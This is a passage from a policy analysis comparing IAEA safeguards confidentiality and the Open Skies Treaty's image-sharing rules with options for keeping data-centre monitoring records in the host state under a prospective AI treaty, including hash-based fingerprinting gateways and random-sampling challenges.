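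The yearly report gives the Board conclusions of different strengths. The most favourable, called the broader conclusion, covers undeclared material and activities as well as declared material. The agency had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The agency could draw no conclusion for states that still use an outdated version of the simplified protocol for countries with little nuclear material.

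The public gets a shorter document, the Safeguards Statement. At the June 2026 meeting, Australia asked the agency to release the statement for 2025, along with the background to it and a summary. The agency had published the previous year's statement and background.

The Board receives more information when a case becomes contentious. The IAEA (2026) sent it a restricted report on Iran that described the agency's dealings with the Iranian government in detail, and the Board made the report public on 4 March 2026. Paragraph 5 allows specific information to go to the Board if the agency's work requires it. Confidentiality is thus strongest for a host that nobody suspects. Once suspicion arises, the governments on the Board, some of which may be the host's rivals, may receive details about its facilities. The images and measurements can stay in the agency's files even then, but a host assessing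 how well its secrets are protected would need to consider what the agency has told the Board about contested cases as well as paragraph 5.

### The agency as judge

The IAEA has to reach a conclusion about each state every year, or explain why it cannot, whereas the test-ban centre leaves the final judgement to its members.

The agency's staff do the technical analysis, comparing a state's declarations with the agency's own measurements and everything else it knows about the state. If something does not fit, the protocol requires the agency to let the state explain before drawing a conclusion. Much of the data comes from the state's own accounting system, but paragraph 7 of the model agreement also requires the agency to make independent measurements and observations.

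The Board then decides how to respond to a serious problem. Under paragraph 19, it can act if the agency is unable to confirm that all the material is still in peaceful use, even without finding that anyone stole plutonium or built a bomb. A state that withholds information from inspectors therefore cannot rely on the lack of evidence against it. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. The possible measures, which Rockwood summarises, include reporting the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, calling for the return of materials and equipment, and suspending its privileges as a member. Arbitrators may not review the Board's finding under paragraph 19, although they can hear most other disputes about the agreement.

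In January 2026 the agency applied the same standard to Iran, where it had stopped verification at the nuclear facilities attacked by Israel and the United States when the attacks began in June 2025. According to the IAEA (2026), it wrote to Tehran that it could not conclude that there had been no diversion unless Iran supplied declarations and reports on the affected facilities and let inspectors in to verify them. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards impossible.

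The case of Ukraine shows how the agency can report a gap in its knowledge without accusing the host. According to the EEAS statement, the agency again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukrainian control prevented it from verifying some declared material. But the agency still drew the ordinary conclusion for 2025 and found no sign of a proliferation concern. An AI treaty would need a similar range of findings, because a custodian that could only answer "compliant" or "in breach" would often have to guess when logs were missing.

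An agency that judges compliance from confidential data is especially useful to states that lack the experts to analyse raw data, because it gives them an answer they can act on. However, if the agency makes an error, no one else may notice.

### Conclusions that other members cannot check

Nobody outside the IAEA can repeat the analysis behind a safeguards conclusion, because the accounts, images and sample results stay in the agency's files. The test-ban centre, by contrast, gives seismologists in any member state the data they need to repeat its analysis. IAEA members know when the agency has cleared a country, but they cannot check whether the measurements were good, whether an analyst overlooked a discrepancy or whether two countries with similar problems received similar treatment.

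The last worry has grown as the agency has tailored its work to individual states. It now considers each state as a whole, including how well the national authorities control nuclear material. This lets it send inspectors where they are most needed, but two countries with the same kind of reactor may face different checks, for reasons that other members can only partly see. Even the European Union, which supports this practice, told the Board that it looked forward to more information on how the approach was developing.

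The agency has replied mainly by pointing to its procedures. In a report to the Board, the IAEA (2014) promised to consult each state when developing that state's plan, especially about checks in the field, and to use uniform processes. It also said that the approach would create no new rights or obligations for either side. Under its guidance, the agency must independently obtain or validate the information on which it bases its conclusions. Members can also monitor the agency through the experts and technical help that several of them provide, and through a standing advisory group on safeguards, which has existed for 50 years and to which Australia has contributed experts.

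These are reasonable answers to the charge of favouritism. They are less helpful to a member that wants to know whether a particular conclusion is right, since staff can follow a uniform procedure and still misread a photograph. A government with good intelligence can compare the agency's findings with its own, and anyone with enough money can buy commercial satellite images. Most members can do little more than judge the agency by its record.

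The agency's mistakes are also much more likely to come to light when it wrongly casts doubt on a state than when it wrongly clears one. A state wrongly doubted knows its own plants, receives the agency's findings and has every reason to protest. If the agency clears a state that is cheating, that state has every reason to keep quiet, and nobody else has the files. Rivals in an AI treaty would worry most about missed cheating. A confidential AI custodian could reduce that risk by having a second team, drawn from states that distrust the host, redo a sample of its cases inside the building. The files would stay where they were, but more people would know the host's secrets, including some from the countries it least wanted to have them.

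## Open Skies: states hold copies of the same images, with no central custodian

Members of the Open Skies Treaty fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. The state making the flight and the state being photographed each get a set of the images, and any other member can buy copies. The treaty's common body, the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, is a committee of member governments that allocates flights and discusses disputes. The treaty gives it no image archive or analysts, so members do not have to rely on an agency whose files they cannot check.

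President Eisenhower proposed such flights to the Soviet Union in 1955, but Moscow rejected them as a cover for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. Governments signed the treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the treaty had 34 members and had produced more than 1,500 flights by the time the United States left in November 2020.

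### One flight and its film

The official text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) regulates the timing and conduct of flights in detail. If Germany wants to photograph bases in Georgia, for example, it must announce its arrival at least 72 hours ahead and notify all the other members at the same time. Georgia may insist on supplying the aircraft. If it doesn't, Germany brings its own and Georgian inspectors examine it. The sensor covers open only from outside, so the crew cannot film on the way in.

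After landing in Georgia, the Germans hand over their planned route, normally at least 24 hours before the observation flight. Georgia has four hours to accept it or propose changes, for example because of the weather, but no change may keep any point in the country out of view. Georgia therefore has about a day to hide whatever it can move or cover along the route. During the flight, it may have two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one monitor for each sensor control station.

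Cameras may have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, so they cannot show objects closer together than that as separate. An analyst could tell a tank from a lorry in such an image but could not recognise a face. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar, although Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that members were using only photographic and video cameras in 2021. All sensors must be commercially available to every member, and every member may take part in certifying them.

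Article IX governs the images. The crew may not transmit them from the aircraft, and both sides must be present when the film is placed in sealed containers. The state that develops the film must let up to two officials from the other state watch every step, from breaking the seal to making the copies. Each roll carries a test strip of 21 graded exposures, which shows whether processing has degraded the images.

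If there is one negative, the observing state keeps it and the host gets a duplicate made directly from it. If there are two, the state that did not supply the aircraft chooses first. Similar rules cover magnetic tape and other media. Davis describes a gradual move from film to digital cameras.

The observing state and the host both sign a mission report, which goes to all members within seven days. It lists the route, the weather, when and where each sensor was running, and roughly how much it recorded, so members can see what is available. Any member may order copies of the data from the observing state, provided that member tells the host. *Treaty on Open Skies*, a summary by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes this as an option to purchase the data.

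Article IX requires that the images "be made available to States Parties" and "be used exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". Those purposes are broad. The preamble mentions openness about military activities, the monitoring of arms control agreements, conflict prevention and crisis management. Nobody is responsible for checking how a state party uses its images.

### Why identical copies deter forgery

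If Germany published a picture with extra tanks added, Georgia could produce its own copy without them. Georgia also could not plausibly call a genuine picture fake, because its own copy would match. The choice between two negatives discourages cheating before the flight, since a state that loaded poor film into one of the cameras might end up with that film. Neither side can remove images of an inconvenient part of the flight unnoticed, because the signed mission report records when the sensors were on.

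If the two copies differed, outsiders would still have to work out who had altered one. Test-ban data carry a digital signature for this purpose, while the 1992 rules for film rely on seals, witnesses and the original negative. Copies also protect an image only after it is taken, so they cannot show what the host moved into a hangar the day before the flight.

The treaty makes it hard to lie about what an image shows, but each government interprets the images for itself and may reach a different conclusion. Complaints about compliance go to the commission, which acts only if no member objects, so the accused state, as a member, can block action.

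### What small states gained

Most members have little or no access to reconnaissance satellites, and Davis describes the flights as an independent source of intelligence for small and medium-sized European states. These states do not need their own aircraft, since they can join another member's flight, borrow a plane or order the images afterwards. In February 2020 Estonia and Lithuania joined an American flight over Kaliningrad, the heavily armed Russian exclave on Lithuania's border. Any treaty member could obtain copies of the images, so neither country had to rely on the satellite images an ally chose to share.

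Satellites often provide comparable or better pictures, but they follow fixed orbits and clouds can block their view. Open Skies flights also bring officers from rival armies together. Graef, quoted in *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* (Reif and Bugos, 2021), argued that no amount of national surveillance technology could replace those contacts.

A host state also benefits from having a copy of the images taken under the treaty, because it can work out exactly what it has revealed. When a country is photographed from space, it can only guess what its rivals have seen.

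The benefits were uneven, however. The Russian Foreign Ministry considered the treaty useful to all members, but complained that NATO countries could share their images of Russia with one another, while Russia had nobody to get images of NATO countries from because they did not fly over each other. The complaint had some basis, since one allied flight over Russia could supply the whole alliance, while Russia had to make its own flights over NATO territory.

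### Why the United States left

US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty but might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The main dispute was over where aircraft could fly. In 2014 Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres, saying a Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. It had also closed a strip along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia.

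The treaty keeps aircraft at least 10 kilometres from the border of any non-member. According to an article-by-article analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the rule limits how much of a neighbouring country the sensors accidentally record. Russia recognises Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, which would make them non-members, but other members regard them as part of Georgia. Georgia responded by banning Russian flights. In 2018 the dispute prevented agreement on quotas, and no regular treaty flights took place.

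The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, adds restrictions over Chechnya and Moscow to the list and reports that the Trump administration gave Russian noncompliance as its main reason for leaving. Russia denied any violation and complained about, among other things, American limits on its flights over Hawaii. According to Davis, no other member suggested that Russia's breaches were serious enough to endanger the treaty. Russia had also allowed the February 2020 flight to cover 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad.

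Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using the images to help it target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons. American politicians had worried about this kind of use for years. In 2016 three House committee chairmen urged President Obama to reject Russia's new digital cameras, which they saw as a tool for espionage, but his administration let the flights go ahead.

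If Pompeo was right, Russia broke Article IX's limit on how the images may be used. The charge is almost impossible to test from outside, because a picture that shows whether a base has grown also shows where the base is. The harm may have been small, since Russia has satellites and the treaty capped the resolution. Even so, any promise about use is weak because the host knows what images its rival has but cannot see what the rival does with them.

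### Russia asks for written guarantees

Russia objected to the onward transfer of images to the United States. In *Open Skies Treaty Options in Case of Withdrawal*, Sokov (2020) warned in April 2020, before the United States announced its withdrawal, that NATO members would go on photographing Russia and share the results with Washington, while Russia would no longer be able to fly over the United States. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues*, report that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said at the treaty's review conference that October that America's allies would face "a conflict of obligations".

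It was unclear whether the treaty already banned such transfers. Sokov wrote of an existing obligation not to share data with non-parties. According to an analysis in the online journal Riddle, the treaty did not expressly prohibit sharing, and no technology could fully prevent the data from spreading. The treaty's text partly supports both views. Article IX makes images available to members and restricts how they are used, which suggests that outsiders should not get them, but it does not directly address what a member may do with its copy. Article XV, on withdrawal, has no rule about images, so it did not require the United States to return or destroy the ones it had.

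On 12 November 2020 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, set two conditions for staying in the treaty. The other members had to promise in writing not to send data from flights over Russia to the United States, and not to block Russian flights over American bases in Europe. According to Riddle, Poland had allegedly refused one leg of such a flight, over an American missile defence site, although Russia flew that leg later.

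Russia then proposed amending the commission's decision on data security to explicitly ban transfers to non-members. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) dates the draft to November, while Davis and Graef date it to 11 December. TASS reported that Konstantin Gavrilov, head of the Russian delegation in Vienna, told Russian television that partners who wanted the treaty to survive should guarantee that the images were classified and would not reach third parties. The members agreed to discuss the draft on 25 January 2021.

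Before that meeting, on 22 December, Russia sent the other members a diplomatic note asking them to accept the draft in legally binding form by the end of the year and saying it would otherwise begin to withdraw. Sixteen European members, including France and Germany, refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the commission. Russia announced on 15 January that it was starting the withdrawal process. At the commission's meeting later that month, Gavrilov claimed to have "clear evidence" that Washington had asked its allies to sign papers promising to keep supplying the images, according to *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2021).

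The Biden administration told Moscow on 27 May 2021 that it would not rejoin the treaty, and Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal on 18 June. When the remaining members met in July to discuss the consequences, Ryabkov told them, "The train has left," citing the refused guarantees. Russia left on 18 December.

### Cause or pretext

Some of Russia's behaviour suggests that it had already decided to leave. It allowed ten days over Christmas for an answer to a question that the commission was due to discuss in January. It had stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that, according to Graef, practically ruled out foreign ones. Five days before the note, President Putin said publicly that Russia could not let NATO members make flights and give everything to the Americans. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official and NATO deputy secretary-general, thought the Russians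 wanted to show they would not be "pushed around".

The military harm from onward transfer was probably modest as well. The United States has excellent satellites and would seldom have learned much from an allied photograph at 30-centimetre resolution that it could not learn some other way.

But the grievance had a real basis. Sokov had foreseen it, the treaty text left a gap, and the withdrawal bill that the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, adopted in May 2021 cited continued US access to the images through its allies. *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, an academic article, attributes Russia's exit to both political motives and this concern.

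The best clue to how much the data mattered to Russia came in February 2021, when Ryabkov said that Moscow might reconsider its withdrawal if the United States returned. As a member, the United States would have been entitled to order every image of Russia. Moscow was therefore willing to let Washington have the images as long as Russia could photograph American territory in return. The loss of that exchange was the main cause of Russia's withdrawal. The loss would have been one-sided if remaining members had passed images to the United States, which could then have kept much of what the treaty gave it without accepting any flights over its own territory.

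The European members could have tested Moscow's sincerity by signing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they waited instead, perhaps hoping that Biden would rejoin or that Russia would back down. But Sokov doubted that Moscow would have found any assurance credible. Two allied intelligence services can share an image without leaving a trace the host could find.

A treaty could reduce this problem by marking each member's copy differently, so that a leaked image could be traced to the member that leaked it. But forgery is easy to expose because the copies are identical, so someone would have to keep an unmarked original for comparison. Marking also would not reveal a transfer that stayed secret. The more practical remedy is to agree at the start whether a departing member's allies may still collect data on the remaining states, and what the departing member must do with the copies it has.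 An AI treaty would need such a clause even more than Open Skies did, because a data-centre log passed to a former member might contain a method that it could use for years.

### The treaty with 32 members

The treaty still has 32 members, all listed in *Open Skies Consultative Commission* by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the commission's meetings. They include Ukraine, Georgia, Turkey and most of NATO. A Belarusian diplomat said in October 2025 that the two departures had cut the area open to flights by 80%, according to the Belarusian state news agency BelTA (*MFA*, 2025).

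Open Skies flights continue, and the treaty's members held their fifth review conference in Vienna in October 2025. The German government's report to the Bundestag for 2025 lists twelve flights in which Germany took part, eight of them its own. Germany flew over Georgia and over NATO allies Norway, the Baltic states, Canada, Czechia, Romania, France, Portugal and Spain. Before the withdrawals from the treaty, almost a third of all flights had crossed Russia or Belarus, and Graef notes that NATO members did not fly over one another. The procedures work as before, but they now mostly produce pictures of friendly countries, which do little to settle a dispute between rivals.

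Belarus used to share Russia's aircraft and has none of its own. It told the conference that it had asked Germany and Romania about leasing one, but that they had refused to discuss this in the current political and military circumstances. As a member, Belarus is still entitled under Article IX to order images from other states' flights. The treaty does not expressly stop it from passing pictures of NATO territory to Russia, so the gap that worried Moscow in 2020 also exists in the other direction.

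## Keeping the data in the host state

Once NATO members had images of Russia, Moscow could not get them back or check who else saw them. A state can avoid that problem and still allow verification by refusing to let copies leave the country. Inspectors can read the records there and go home without them. Alternatively, the operator, which runs the data centre and has to show compliance, can store the records while the verifier, which checks compliance, holds only their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but if anyone changes the file, the two no longer match.

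### Reading sensitive files inside the country

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, allows states to request on-premises examination for their most sensitive nuclear designs, in which inspectors read a file inside the host state and take no copy away. According to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a document may stay in the host state "provided that it remained available for ready further examination".

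The state decides which designs are particularly sensitive, and paragraph 8 gives the agency no right to dispute the choice. In return, the state has to keep the documents where inspectors can come back to them. The option to keep documents in the state covers only design information, not the state's reports on its nuclear material. The agency's safeguards rules of the 1960s had required states to submit their designs, with no such alternative.

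The United States lets companies request this option. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants and passes their information to the IAEA. The NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a regulation dating from 1980, allows a company to ask the commission not to send the IAEA particularly sensitive information that the company normally keeps confidential. The company must identify the document or the relevant part when it submits the information, and must give full reasons. The commission weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and considers the IAEA's duty to protect secrets. If it grants the request, it chooses a place where the IAEA can readily examine the document.

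The company does not make the final decision about where the file is kept, because it has already given the file to its own government, which may decide that the file would be safe enough in Vienna. The government of an AI company in the same position might care more about the treaty than about the company's trade secrets.

The regulation also goes further than paragraph 8 by allowing the NRC to withhold certain information from the agency entirely, even within the United States, where the safeguards agreements permit it. The United States probably had more freedom to set such terms than most hosts have, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige it to accept safeguards. If an AI treaty gave every host this power, rivals would not know what a host had withheld.

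Having inspectors examine material on the host's premises protects secrets better than a promise of confidentiality does. The host can see which pages inspectors open and can end the session. If a secret leaks later, the host has a fairly short list of people who could have leaked it. If the host leaves the treaty, no copy remains in a foreign archive. Inspectors will remember some of what they read, but they can't memorise a trained model.

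The host could, however, swap the document between visits. This risk is limited in a nuclear plant because inspectors can compare the plans with the building. Baker and colleagues describe how the IAEA inspects plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or piping. Inspectors have no physical structure to compare with the log of a finished training run, and the log may be the only detailed account of what happened. They could solve part of this problem by calculating a hash of each file they read and taking only the hash home. If the file did not match the hash on their next visit, they would know that someone had changed it, but they still would not know whether the original file was true.

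### A draft AI agreement that keeps training data at home but exports the model

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 uses on-premises examination for some records and foreign custody for others. Under Article IV, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval. Before such a run starts, the state must report it to the treaty's secretariat (the Coalition Technical Body) and give the secretariat's staff supervised access to all the training data, with safeguards against copying. The staff may examine data and code at the training facility or through "secure mechanisms" that the secretariat approves. The draft does not specify who chooses between the two, and a cautious host would want to make that choice itself.

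Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the training run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The inspectors "may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility". According to the drafters' commentary, the access restrictions are meant to protect material such as health information, classified data, trade secrets and banking records.

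So far, the draft applies paragraph 8 to AI. But the host must also give the technical body checkpoints of the model on request, including the final one. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and anyone with the final checkpoint and suitable chips can run the model. The draft stops inspectors from taking away the materials used to build the model but lets the secretariat request the model itself.

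Under Article X, the technical body must pass everything it "receives or generates" to the United States and China, without filtering or withholding anything. The article's list of examples does not include checkpoints, but the list is open-ended and covers any information relevant to compliance. It would be hard to argue that a model trained under treaty supervision is not covered.

| Material | What the draft requires | Who could end up with a copy |
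|---|---|---|
| Training data and code | Supervised access, on site or through an approved secure mechanism | Nobody abroad, if staff read them on site |
| Checkpoints and final model | Host supplies them on request | Technical body, and apparently the United States and China |
| Register of chips and their locations | Host updates it at least every 90 days | Technical body, United States and China |
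| Monitoring data and inspection results | Technical body passes them on unfiltered | United States and China |

Suppose a Brazilian bank trains a model in the monitored range on its customers' records. Inspectors read the records in São Paulo and leave without them. The technical body then asks for the finished model, and copies could reach the United States and China. Brazil has no matching right to American or Chinese models. The Executive Council, which initially consists of those two countries, may share sensitive information with governments it invites to its discussions, but it does not have to invite Brazil.

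Scher and colleagues propose this arrangement because they believe that the United States and China will insist on judging compliance from their own analysis, and an agreement without both countries would not be worth having. The draft also limits the value of a copied model by allowing runs in this range to use only methods from an approved list, though this would do little to reassure a company whose income depends on the model.

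Article X requires precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, but these cannot keep anything from two countries that are entitled to all of it. The commentary mentions a rule that intelligence services often use, under which the recipient may not pass on information without the originator's permission. This would suit hosts better, and they could ask for the same condition on checkpoints. They could also ask the technical body to test checkpoints at the training facility, since one purpose of monitoring these runs is to learn what new models can do, which doesn't require exporting them.

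For data centres that matter to national security, Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The drafters concede that other members might consider this unfair. This arrangement could also disadvantage the host, because automated monitoring produces more records, and under Article X those records also go to Washington and Beijing.

### The operator keeps the data and the verifier keeps hashes

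Hashes can let the operator keep the records without being able to rewrite them unnoticed. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway for all traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world. They have not yet tested the whole device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

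1. The gateway taps every data cable that connects the chips to the outside. It can sit just behind the point where internet encryption ends, so that it reads the traffic in plain form.
2. It calculates a hash for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light in the fibre, gives the operator the same signal. The operator can then check that nothing except hashes goes out.
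3. The operator stores the data behind the hashes, mainly users' requests and the model's answers, for as long as the treaty requires.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them. The operator looks up which requests and answers each hash covers and sends them to a separate checking facility.
5. The facility runs the requests again, confirms that the answers are the same and recalculates the hash. If it matches, the verifier can be confident that the data centre originally did this work. The verifier learns the result without seeing the data.

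Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model sends an answer of 120 tokens, then one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator has to produce both requests and both answers.

If each hash covers a larger group of packets, the verifier has fewer hashes to store but the checking facility has more work to repeat. Checking a single hash of a whole month's traffic would take a month of computing. Very small groups endanger the operator's secrets, because a hash hides its contents only if there are too many possibilities to guess. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary and match the results to recover the text. Cankaya and colleagues find that this problem disappears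 if each hash covers about 100 packets.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Each can observe the other's components through splitters but cannot interfere with them. The gateway also overwrites technical fields in the packets and evens out their timing, since an operator could use either to send hidden messages. Some of these fields need random values, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two numbers.

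Storage turns out to be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and assume that every token leaves in its own 200-byte package:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second

That comes to about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on 45,000 large hard disks. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. If the gateway hashed every packet separately, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Hashing packets in groups of 150 would reduce that to about 1.3 petabytes. These are upper limits, and better data management could make them much smaller. Even so, no team of inspectors could read the whole archive in a reading room.

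This is probably the best arrangement for a host that wants to keep its data at home and still convince its rivals. The archive stays in the country. The hashes would reveal little beyond the amount of traffic, so the verifier could give them to every treaty member, much as the CTBTO in Vienna shares seismic readings. If the host left the treaty, other governments would have only the hashes, so Russia's complaint about Open Skies images could not arise.

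The scheme has limits for a treaty on training, because the gateway observes only what enters and leaves, and a hidden training run could occupy many chips while sending out very little. The design therefore aims to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the building, not to detect the work itself. It depends on guards and cameras to ensure that nothing leaves by another route. An operator might also hide information inside the model's own answers, which Cankaya and colleagues consider by far the largest remaining gap. To close it, the operator would have to make the model's calculations exactly repeatable, so that any altered answer failed the check.

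### How many challenges are enough

The verifier does not need to check everything. The model safeguards agreement in the NPT Briefing Book already lists random sampling among the techniques that the IAEA should use, and the mathematics favours the inspector. Suppose the operator has misreported a share p of its records and the verifier challenges k of them at random. The chance that it hits at least one false record is:

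1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of p = 0.001, or one false record in a thousand, and k = 3,200 challenges. Each challenge has a 99.9% chance of landing on a true record, so the chance that all 3,200 do is 0.999^3200, or about 4%. The verifier therefore has about a 96% chance of catching the operator.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 challenges work as well for a trillion records as for a million. This also helps the host, because the operator has to send the checking facility very little of the archive. If each hash covers 150 packets of 200 bytes, the operator sends about 96 megabytes of answers, plus the requests that produced them, out of an archive of 1,260 petabytes.

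Rarer cheating takes more work to find, as the same formula shows.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 challenges find one | Challenges needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.99% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 320,000 |

These figures hold only if the facility recognises every false record it receives and the operator cannot predict which hashes the verifier will choose. If the facility missed half of the false records, the 96% would fall to about 80%.

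A more serious difficulty is that p measures a share of the records, while a treaty on training has to limit the amount of computing. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the capacity is 100 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 top-end chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where their ban starts, so 100 chips would take about four months. The verifier therefore also has to add up the declared work and confirm that it accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and warn that measurements from outside the chips always leave a margin of error. At a site of this size, even a 0.1% margin would leave room for a banned run.

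### When the operator cannot or will not produce the data

If the operator destroys the data, the verifier cannot recover it from the hash, and if the operator refuses a challenge, the verifier cannot use the hash to force a response. In this respect a hash is weaker than a seal on a container of uranium, because inspectors who find a broken seal can still open the container and measure what is inside.

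If host states had kept their recordings and sent the CTBTO only hashes, it would have needed their cooperation to examine any data on the alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020. The CTBTO could have used the hashes to detect a doctored recording, but not to recover a missing one.

A treaty can make up for this only by attaching consequences to missing data, such as presuming a violation when a host refuses to cooperate. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues set out steps that start with a request for clarification and move through closer investigation of the suspect site to more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the host switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. The penalty for missing data would have to be close to the penalty for a banned run, because otherwise a guilty host would prefer to claim that a disk had failed.

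With 45,000 disks, however, some will break every year and lose data. If the treaty allowed the loss of one record in a thousand, a cheat could arrange to lose exactly the records that would reveal its violation. Spare copies would make accidental losses rare. The treaty could also require operators to report lost data promptly, before the verifier has chosen which hashes to challenge, so that they could not invent a loss after seeing the list.

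The parties would also have to decide how long operators must keep the data. Storing requests for a long time is dangerous for users, and Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for perhaps only days, especially when checks find no discrepancies. But the data centre would then have nothing left to examine if an accusation came years later, as one did over the 2020 test. Another of their options would ease this conflict by having the verifier choose hashes blindly soon after receiving them and the operator keep only the data behind those hashes. Later investigators would have a small random sample, which could reveal widespread cheating but would probably miss a single event.

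Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data in the owner's jurisdiction, which may not be the host state. If a German hospital rents chips in Norway, Germany has at least as good a claim as Norway to decide where the patients' records are kept. Large customers could keep their own logs and submit them when asked. The sovereignty argument would then support storing some monitoring data outside the host state, and the verifier would depend on many more parties to answer its challenges.

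### The facility that does the checking

A challenge requires the operator to give data to a checking facility, so the dispute over custody arises again there. Cankaya and colleagues leave this facility outside the scope of their design. The facility may receive only a small volume of requests and answers, but it cannot repeat the work without the model that produced the answers. The operator would therefore also have to send the model, which is its most valuable file.

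*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that all parties would have to be confident that a shared site for repeating work was secure enough not to leak sensitive information about that work. The paper calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order" and includes it among the projects that governments would have to start early.

Baker and colleagues describe in more detail who would control what. The verifier would supply, guard and run the chips and other equipment, because its main worry is that the host could rig the results. The host mainly fears leaks, so it, or someone it trusts, would control the outer room around the equipment. Whoever controlled the room would restrict communications, supervise the people inside, check that they left with no unauthorised storage devices and, if necessary, shield the room against radio signals.

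The plan leaves the facility's location open. If the facility were in the verifier's country, the host would lose the control over its data that it wanted to keep. A neutral country would need a seat agreement like Austria's, and the host would have to trust that country to respect it while a copy of the host's model was there. If the facility were in the host state, the data would never cross a border, and the host could cut off the building if it suspected theft. A cautious government would probably accept only this last option.

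The verifier would accept storage in the host state only if the host's police stayed away from the equipment. It would want at least the protection against search and seizure that the IAEA's cameras have, and probably a right to treat any entry as a breach. A government that insisted on its territorial jurisdiction would therefore have a room on its territory that its police could not enter. The verifier could probably never take the equipment back either, since a host would not let disks that had held its model leave the country. If every host insisted on its own facility, the verifier would have to equip and guard dozens of them. Even the few clusters that Baker and colleagues have in mind would take considerable work to build.

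Very little information has to leave the facility. If each challenge produces only a pass or a fail, the results of 3,200 challenges fit into 400 bytes, far too little to contain a model. Fixed tests can work this way, but their designers have to foresee every trick. Human experts can investigate anything odd, but they learn secrets as they work. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteers as one way to protect those secrets. They also consider AI agents, whose memory the parties could wipe afterwards, though both sides would have to trust the agents.

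The limit on what data leaves the host state would come under pressure as soon as a check failed, because the verifier would want to know why and a pass-or-fail result would not explain it. Baker and colleagues envisage letting the tests disclose more and allowing a growing number of people to examine the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's own employees. Eventually the verifier might read the code directly, which they acknowledge would break confidentiality. Suspicion weakens confidentiality at the IAEA too, so before signing, a host state would need to know how far these steps could go and who could order them.

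Some of the technology exists on a small scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. According to Baker and colleagues, the pilot used confidential computing, in which chips run only a program that both sides have approved and hide each side's data from the other. But the partners were not rivals, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions.

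Until states have a facility they trust, they would have to rely on older methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technology that is not ready. A host that refused to send its data abroad would then have to let more foreign inspectors into its buildings, which many governments would find at least as hard to accept.

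## What data-centre records reveal, and to whom

How sensitive a data centre's monitoring data are depends on which records a treaty collects. Some records are almost public already, such as power use, which shows in the heat the centre gives off. Others, such as the requests people type into a chatbot, may contain a patient's symptoms or a ministry's plans. Countries that host test-ban monitoring stations lose little by sharing seismic readings, but few data-centre records disclose as little or are as easy to obtain from neighbouring countries.

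### From the power meter to users' requests

The table ranks eight kinds of record from least to most sensitive, by the worst use anyone could make of them. The order is a matter of judgement. For example, a government that feared only foreign rivals would consider model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, more sensitive than users' requests.

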